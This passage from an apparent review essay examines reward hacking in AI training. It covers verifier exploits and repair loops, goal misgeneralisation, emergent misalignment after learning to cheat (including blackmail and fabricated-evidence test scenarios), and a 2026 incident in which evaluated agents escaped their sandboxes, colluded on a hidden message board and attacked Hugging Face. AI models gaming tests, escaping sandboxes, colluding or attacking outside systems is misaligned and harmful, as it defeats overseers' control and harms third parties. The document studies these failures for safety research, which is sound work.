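The models behind these averages differed widely. One read its opponent's instructions in 60 per cent of runs, while five never did. In further tests with five models, most cheated more as the games got harder, and explicitly forbidding cheating reduced it but did not stop it. For the two files that agents only had to read, the program recorded whether an agent had opened the file, but not whether this helped it win. A model that does not exploit planted flaws may still exploit unknown ones.

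Designers can also plant flaws to estimate how thorough a search is. Suppose a designer plants ten flaws, and a search finds eight of them and 20 real ones. If real flaws are as easy to find as planted ones, the search found about 80 per cent of them, so there are about 25 real flaws and five remain. But designers can plant only flaws they have thought of, and the real ones they missed are probably harder to find, so more than five probably remain. Bergdahl and colleagues' five traps were a small test of this kind, and their method found all of them.

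### Weaker models against stronger ones

Designers can't test an environment with models that don't exist yet. Zeng and colleagues tested whether current models could prepare environments for stronger ones. They had a weaker model, GPT-5.6-Luna, repair 102 Terminal-Bench tasks, and then had stronger models attack the repaired tasks. They first moved each verifier to a separate sandbox and copied over only the files it needed to check, then ran up to 15 rounds of attack and repair. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5.

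| Type of attempt | Original | Separate sandbox only | After the repair loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack without help | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Attack guided by published exploits | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| Attack with access to the verifier's code | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |
| Honest attempt | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |

The separate sandbox was essential against known exploits. When Zeng and colleagues ran the loop without it, attacks guided by published exploits still succeeded 82.0 per cent of the time. Against an attacker that could read the code, further rounds helped, but by less and less. The attacker's success rate fell from 76.8 per cent after two rounds to 67.0 per cent after ten.

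Agents in training normally can't read the verifier, but they receive a reward after every attempt and can learn how the verifier behaves over thousands of attempts. Their success rate could end up anywhere between the 12.1 per cent found without access to the verifier and 63.1 per cent, or higher if they learn exploits that Opus 5 did not find.

Zeng and colleagues tested only tasks that Luna could solve, since the loop needs an honest solver. This excludes the hardest tasks, where Roth and colleagues' results suggest models may be most likely to cheat. Zhong and colleagues expect models of the same generation to find similar exploits. If so, these repairs are more reliable against current models than later ones.

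### Repairs that block honest solutions

A verifier can stop every exploit by rejecting everything, and the KernelBench loop came close to doing so. To save computing time, Zhong and colleagues had replaced the honest solver with a stored reference solution. That solution did not use the standard method of submitting custom code, so the loop could not detect that the fixer had blocked that method. The final verifier stopped every attack but also rejected every honest solution from the two models used for testing. After the researchers had the fixer relax two of the rules, the verifier accepted 98 and 92 per cent of the two models' honest solutions and still stopped every attack.

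An honest solver reduces this problem but does not remove it. The Terminal-Bench loop included one, yet the share of honest attempts that passed still fell from 76.1 to 65.2 per cent. In one task, agents had to debug a program that fits a statistical model, and some faked the signal that the program had finished. The fixer added a check against a reference calculation, which stopped the faking but also rejected honest programs that used a slightly different formula.

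Zeng and colleagues used stricter checks. One model reviewed each repair, the program re-ran stored solutions, and a solver attempted the task from scratch. Without these checks, the success rate of attackers that could read the code fell from 63.1 to 57.5 per cent, but that of honest attempts fell from 91.2 to 71.2 per cent. The attempt from scratch matters because stored solutions cover only known methods. After one repair, all 11 stored solutions still worked, but the new one failed because a file it needed was no longer passed on.

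Rajan found similar problems with tests that a language model had written to block particular exploits. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 rejected the official fix. In a run that did not check the tests against the official fix, a language-model judge reported that seven of eight exploitable tasks had been repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one repair.

When the verifier also provides the reward, a wrong rejection teaches the agent to avoid a method that works. Xiaomi looked for verifier errors in its coding tasks by having one agent attempt each task four times. Another agent judged the results and flagged correct solutions that had failed and wrong ones that had passed.

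### Flaws that need more than one agent

The attackers in these repair loops work alone, so they would not find a flaw like the one in the corridor, which appears only when two agents move at once. A single agent could trigger other flaws but would have no reason to. For example, a tester alone in the hide-and-seek arena could have kept using the ramps and would not have needed box surfing.

Other flaws let agents help or harm one another. In the failed robotics experiment by Dennis and colleagues, the level generator favoured one side, which a test with only one agent could not have shown. Roth and colleagues' two-player games let one agent read or change another's instructions and measure how often models do so, but they don't search for unknown flaws or test whether agents collude.

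Training an attacker against a frozen opponent, as researchers did with the Go program KataGo, is a more open-ended search. But a frozen opponent can't learn to co-operate with the attacker, so this method won't find exploits that two agents have to learn together. The Avalon audit covered whole teams, but it relied largely on recorded runs, which show only what those teams did.

Designers could extend the repair loop by giving it two attackers with a shared reward, though none of the studies described here did so. The search would be much larger, since it would have to cover pairs of strategies. The honest solver would also have to be a team, because some repairs would block co-operation as well as collusion. For example, if one agent can pass stolen answers to another through a shared file, banning shared files would stop the cheating but also prevent the teamwork that the environment is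 meant to train.

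## Moving agents into more complex settings

Safety researchers study harmless cases, such as a seeker that rides a box around a simulated arena, because developers use similar training to produce agents that write software, run commands on networked computers and control robots.

1. Environments allow behaviours that their designers missed.
2. Training finds the ones that earn reward.
3. Richer settings allow more of them.
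4. Good conduct in a simple environment is therefore weak evidence of good conduct in a complex one.

Dharna and colleagues go further, arguing that if AI systems can find creative ways around guardrails, nobody can guarantee that deploying them is safe. But few technologies come with a guarantee of safety, and the four steps lead to a weaker conclusion.

Strong evidence supports the first step. Published collections contain only surprising cases, but the audits of coding tasks started from ordinary benchmarks and still found exploitable flaws in a sixth to more than half of the tasks, depending on the benchmark and the attacker.

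The second step needs qualifying, because agents in training often miss exploits that would increase their reward. For example, hide-and-seek agents in arenas without walls never discovered box surfing. Rajan examined solutions that developers had used to train a coding model because the solutions had passed their tests. He ran 873 of them alongside the official fixes and had language models review the differences. The models labelled 6.9 per cent of the solutions wrong, and 5.4 and 2.3 per cent in samples from two other training sets. No person checked these labels. In a different benchmark, an attacker instructed to cheat broke more than half of the tasks, so agents probably leave most loopholes unused unless told to look for them.

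The third step clearly holds for an agent that gains a command line or a network connection. But a richer setting lacks some things the simpler one had. For example, the real world has no collision code with gaps in it. Robotics researchers know this problem well because they have been moving agents out of simulators for more than thirty years.

### From simulated robots to real ones

A policy trained in simulation often performs worse on a real machine, and this drop in performance is called the reality gap. Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey (1995), in *Noise and the Reality Gap*, studied it with the Khepera, a small two-wheeled robot with infrared and light sensors. They built a simulator from measurements of how the real robot's sensors and motors behaved. They then evolved neural networks in the simulator to avoid obstacles or seek light, using different amounts of random noise, and loaded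 the networks onto the real robot.

Networks evolved with a realistic amount of simulated noise behaved almost the same on the real robot as in simulation. The match was poorer when the simulator had no noise or too much. Without noise, a network can come to rely on readings more exact than any real sensor gives. With too much, it can come to rely on the noise itself, since random jitter might, for instance, free a robot that would otherwise stay stuck in a corner.

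Measuring everything is impractical for a more complicated robot. Jakobi later proposed that designers instead randomize, in each trial, whatever the simulator models inaccurately, so that a controller cannot depend on it. Suppose a simulator sets the friction of the floor at 0.5, but the real value could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7. Policy A scores 100 at exactly 0.5 and 20 elsewhere, while policy B scores 80 throughout the range. Training at 0.5 selects A, which will probably fail on the real floor. Training over the whole range selects B, which scores 20 points less than A if the real value is 0.5.

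This remedy became known as domain randomisation after Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) used it in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks from Simulation to the Real World*. They trained a network to locate objects on a table, using only simulated images. They randomised the colours and textures of every surface, the lighting, the camera's position and the clutter on the table, rather than making the images realistic. If the training images vary widely enough, the network should handle the real scene as one more variation. On real photographs, the network located objects to within about 1.5 centimetres, and a robot using it picked up the right object from a cluttered table in 38 of 40 attempts.

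The result is impressive for a network that had never trained on a real photograph, but it concerns only vision. The network had learned the shapes of the objects in training, and a conventional motion planner did the grasping. Tobin and colleagues varied how the scene looked rather than how objects behave on contact.

Domain randomisation also covers only the properties that designers think to vary. Randomising floor friction and box weight in hide-and-seek would not have removed box surfing, because the flaw was in the movement rule.

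### What can outlast an exploit

The reality gap is also the basis for the strongest objection to the safety argument, because an exploit of a simulator bug usually fails where the bug is absent. A real robot could not surf on a box, and Sims's twitching swimmers would not move forward in real water. Even inside the simulator, learning to build forts barely helped the hide-and-seek agents when Baker and colleagues gave them other construction tasks.

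The objection is correct about these cases, so a list of simulator exploits should not be read as a list of future dangers. It is much weaker for software agents, because they often train with the same programs they will work with when people use them. An agent that has learned to look for a bug's official fix in the project's history can do the same in any project that keeps a history.

Training also changes the policy, which the agent keeps when it moves to a new environment. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent must get past obstacles to reach a coin. In the standard training levels, the coin is always at the far right. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, agents still dodged the obstacles skilfully and ran to the right-hand end, often ignoring the coin.

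This is goal misgeneralisation: an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them for something other than what its designers wanted. CoinRun needed no bug and no faulty reward. The reward was for the coin in every training level, but running to the end earned it just as reliably. An agent that loses its exploit tends to fail visibly, like a robot trying to surf on a real box, whereas the CoinRun agents went on competently in the wrong direction. (To say that they "wanted" to reach the end would be shorthand for what they did, since the experiment did not establish what the network represents as a goal.)

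CoinRun also makes the fourth step more precise. Suppose a designer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that an agent will misbehave in a complex setting. Let q be the probability that an agent of this kind would also have misbehaved in the simple environment. If the agent behaves well there, the chance that it will misbehave later becomes

0.2(1 − q) / [0.2(1 − q) + 0.8].

| Chance that the simple test would reveal the problem (q) | Chance of later misbehaviour after a clean test |
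|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 0.1 | 18.4% |
| 0.9 | 2.4% |

The original CoinRun levels belong in the first row. An agent heading for the coin and one heading for the end of the level behave identically there, so it would be impossible to distinguish them even after a million perfect runs. Good conduct in a simple environment can be strong evidence only if the environment offers an opportunity for the misconduct in question.

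Designers can therefore improve a simple environment by adding ways for agents to fail. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in a small share of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. As with domain randomisation, the designers first had to know which feature to vary, in this case the coin's position.

### Learning to cheat in coding environments

Language models might carry over something broader than a wrong destination. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that models that learned reward hacking in one small testbed also did it in domains they had not trained on. This finding shows only that cheating led to more cheating, but researchers at Anthropic have made a larger claim.

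In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues reported that models that learned to hack Anthropic's own coding environments also behaved worse elsewhere, for example by sabotaging safety research and cooperating with malicious users. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour produces bad behaviour in unrelated situations. The post *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* lists three remedies that worked in the Anthropic study: preventing the hacking, adding more varied safety training, and inoculation prompting.

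Inoculation prompting means telling the model during training that the exploit is acceptable. The model still learns to cheat, but it treats cheating as something its instructions permit, which seems to stop it from drawing wider conclusions about how to behave.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced the main effect with a public model, Llama-3.3-70B. They built an environment of 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, so an honest solution would fail. The prompt hinted at ways to cheat, such as ending the program before any test could run. They also made a repaired version in which none of these tricks worked.

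After training, the models faced test situations unrelated to coding problems. In one, a model could use blackmail to stop its company from installing a system that would detect misconduct. In another, it could expand its role at a trading firm by fabricating evidence against a human colleague. These two tests and eight ratings from an automated auditor made up the overall misalignment score.

| Training | Reward hacking | Misalignment afterwards |
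|---|---|---|
| Repaired environment | Not learned | No comparable increase |
| Exploitable environment | Nearly every attempt | 0.25–0.36 in separate runs |
| Exploitable environment with inoculation prompt | Learned | Close to that of models that never hacked |
| Documents approving of hacking, then exploitable environment | Nearly every attempt, learned sooner | 0.37–0.55 in separate runs |

The last row reports a test of whether developers can inoculate a model in advance, in case they do not control its later training. Jose and Stastny first trained the model on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws. The model then described reward hacking favorably, even under hostile questioning, but it became more misaligned than the other models once it learned to hack. A designer who relied on its statements about cheating would have expected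 it to become less misaligned than the others.

Jose and Stastny suggest that ordinary training text already links cheating with bad character, and that the documents failed to break this link and may have strengthened it. In another experiment, documents that linked reward hacking with a particular style of moral reasoning did have the intended effect. Adding a new association therefore seems easier than removing an old one, though the experiments used only one model and one environment.

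The replication supports the Anthropic result, but its scenarios were artificial, and a language model played the auditor and judged the behaviour. Other attempts have had less clear results. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK AI Security Institute, trained several public models to hack coding tasks. According to the summary in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, the models hacked consistently, but the wider misalignment was inconsistent. It appeared mainly in the blackmail and trading-firm scenarios, and not reliably across models or runs. Golechha and colleagues acknowledge that low rates and wide error bars also make it hard to conclude much about inoculation prompting. Learning to hack can evidently worsen a model's behaviour elsewhere, but these results do not show that it usually does.

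Inoculation has some support from simpler experiments. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) trained a smaller model on coding answers that all cheated by hard-coding the expected results. With two of the four prompts tested, the model still did better after training than before. Instructions unrelated to cheating worked much worse, so the content of the prompt evidently matters.

Teaching a model good values first may not remove the need for such measures. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained a model on a short constitution that included a rule against gaming evaluations. They then trained both this model and the original in coding environments that rewarded such gaming. The original model's rate of cheating on one set of impossible tasks rose from 3 to 38 per cent. Models with the constitution learned to cheat too, and monitors caught a smaller share of their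 cheating than of the original model's. However, they still cheated less than the original on short written tasks unlike the training environments.

Repairing the environment removes the reward for cheating, while inoculation limits the damage if cheating happens anyway. If designers know about an exploit, repair is the better first choice, because inoculation leaves them with a model that has practised cheating. Inoculation is more useful for exploits they have missed, provided the prompt covers them.

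### A leaky test suite that did little measurable harm

One careful experiment seems to support the opposite conclusion. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied what happens when a model trains on tests that sometimes accept wrong programs. He preregistered the main analysis, fixing the measure and the threshold for success before seeing the results.

Zhang trained two groups of models on the same 250 short programming tasks. One group received its reward from the original tests, about three per task. The other received it from a separate set of about 105 tests per task. Both groups trained for 400 steps with five random seeds each, and everything else was the same. He then scored both groups on 292 new tasks using the stricter kind of test.

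The group trained on stricter tests finished 0.20 percentage points ahead. The 90 per cent interval ran from 0.42 points behind to 0.74 points ahead, so the result is compatible with no difference. Zhang had decided in advance to treat any difference below 1.5 points as acceptably small.

That threshold is generous for this experiment, because training improved the models by only 2.3 to 2.9 points on one set of new tasks and 1.6 to 1.7 on the other. A loss of 0.75 points, the most that Zhang's analysis allows, would be roughly a third of the benefit of training. The models also had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and Zhang makes no claim about larger models or longer training.

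The share of rewarded answers that the stricter tests would have rejected barely changed during training, from 14.5 per cent in the first quarter to 15.2 per cent in the last. Zhang examined these answers and found that about half were wrong. The rest failed for other reasons, including mistakes in the stricter tests. Untrained models already produced most of the common wrong outputs, so training seems to have rewarded existing errors without teaching the models to look for gaps in the tests.

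The way the algorithm assigns credit helps to explain this. Like the one that trained Avalon-M1-Mini, it compares attempts at the same task, here eight at a time. Suppose five are correct, one is wrong but passes, and two fail. The six that pass each receive an advantage of about 0.58, and the two failures receive −1.73. The wrong program receives the same advantage as the correct ones, so training does not favour it over them. But an exploit that passes when all the honest attempts fail receives all the positive advantage. This happened in Zhang's experiment in about 12 per cent of the groups with at least one passing answer, but apparently not often enough to make wrong answers more common within 400 steps.

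Zhang measured programming ability after models had earned reward for mistakes that looked like honest attempts, whereas the Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues measured conduct outside programming after models had learned to cheat. A model can keep its programming ability and still behave worse elsewhere, so both results can be true. Zhang notes that the wrong answers in his experiment lack the meaning of cheating, which may be what causes the wider misalignment, and that his design does not test this. Running the blackmail and trading-firm scenarios on Zhang's two groups would connect the two results more directly.

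His experiment also produced a practical check. Before training, he sampled 16 answers per task from the untrained model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the stricter ones. This count predicted which tasks would reward such answers during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. On the tasks it flagged, 45.9 per cent of the rewarded answers failed the stricter tests, compared with 2.1 per cent on the others. A designer who has stricter tests can therefore find many of these tasks before training by sampling a few thousand answers.

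### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to break into software and retrieve a hidden answer. It had reduced the models' usual safeguards to measure what they could do. Each agent was supposed to work alone, in a sandbox without internet access.

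Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. In their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

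The sandboxes in which OpenAI tested its agents shared some infrastructure, and agents could use it to leave messages for one another. OpenAI believed that it was running many separate tests with one agent in each. In terms of stochastic games, the shared infrastructure was part of the state, and it turned hundreds of single-agent games into one game with about 1,200 players. The designers had not intended to build a multi-agent environment, so they had not tested it as one.

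| Assumption | What happened | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| Agents in separate sandboxes cannot affect one another | They shared discoveries and divided up work | More isolated sandboxes |
| Sandboxes keep agents off the internet | Agents reached it and attacked outside systems | Tighter limits on internet access |
| Evaluations can run with fewer safeguards because the sandbox will hold | Agents carried on for days before an alert led to their discovery | More monitoring of the agents' written reasoning |

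OpenAI concludes in its technical report on the incident that the guardrails in its public products would have recognised the activity as unsafe. The company also says it quarantined the main model and delayed some of its training, and it has promised stricter checks on models' conduct throughout development. Its account does not show whether these changes work.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs. One of its teams noticed message-board activity and unauthorised internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant it was. Their repairs happened to erase the board, and agents built another within days. The repairs had removed particular weaknesses but had not stopped agents in different sandboxes from communicating,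 which was what mattered.

### Playing a game that did not exist

The agents' behaviour also depended on how they believed they were being scored. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the investigation, they developed a way to cheat on every ExploitGym task within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scorer accept it. OpenAI explains that some agents had read about the test online and learned that the published version also checks how an agent found the answer. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the agents gained nothing by continuing to attack Hugging Face to get round it.

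Unlike the box surfers and boat racers, a language-model agent can read about its environment and act on a mistaken idea of the rules, so designers can't predict its behaviour from the code alone. Removing the reward for an exploit may not stop an agent that still expects to be rewarded.

No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22 per cent), but these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board. Besides wasting computing time, tasks they could not solve honestly gave persistent agents a reason to keep looking for other routes. An obvious change to test would be letting agents report that they cannot solve a task, and giving them some credit when they are right.

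Agents also influenced one another. Some wrote in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised, but carried on. When one hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems, another posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. The 700 participants therefore did not all decide independently to attack. One early success and a persuasive message could account for many of them, so the figure is a poor estimate of how often a single agent would do the same. The agents' behaviour also fits the Avalon-M1 tests, in which agents became less likely over training to report a planned attack to humans, although they almost always refused to join in.

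### What the evaluations can show about training

These models were taking a test that did not update their neural networks, so the incident does not show that reward teaches agents to attack a company. Their task was also to break into software, which makes an attack far more likely than in ordinary office work. TechRadar's *Why are so many AI models going 'rogue'?* gives this as the main explanation, saying that the models did exactly what they were designed to do.

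That explanation is incomplete, because OpenAI traced some of the behaviour to training. The first message appeared in May, when an agent in a reinforcement learning run asked others for a missing file. OpenAI found that unauthorised communication and attempts to probe the surrounding infrastructure became more common over a run that contributed to the main model. In one case, an agent that had to recreate a software package found a way to copy the original instead and received a high reward.

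OpenAI thinks that rewards of this kind may have contributed to the later attack. It also believes that the communication grew out of legitimate training in which agents work as a team through an approved tool. If OpenAI is right, this would be a clear example of the safety argument, in which flawed environments reward a habit that causes much more harm in a setting with more to exploit. But nobody has trained a comparable model without those flaws or without the team training. OpenAI also searched its old records with monitors it had improved using what it learned from the incident. The rising rates are good evidence that the behaviour existed before the evaluation, but weaker evidence of what caused it.

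The incidents at Anthropic and Meta involved a simpler mistake. TechRadar reports that an outside company, Irregular, was testing both developers' models in environments that unintentionally had internet access. Claude models attacked the systems of three companies during a hacking exercise, and a Meta model attacked one. The agents did not have to defeat any barrier, so these cases provide little evidence about how well models can escape a working sandbox.

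We learn more from them about whether an agent will notice that it has left the exercise. Khursheed and colleagues cite Anthropic's account of a Claude model that kept attacking real targets after arguing that they were simulated. An agent that has met only practice targets could reasonably infer this, much as running to the right was a reasonable way to find the coin. Domain randomisation trains a network to treat the real world as one more variation of the simulator. That helps a robot pick up objects, but it is dangerous in an agent that has learned to attack whatever it finds in the simulator.
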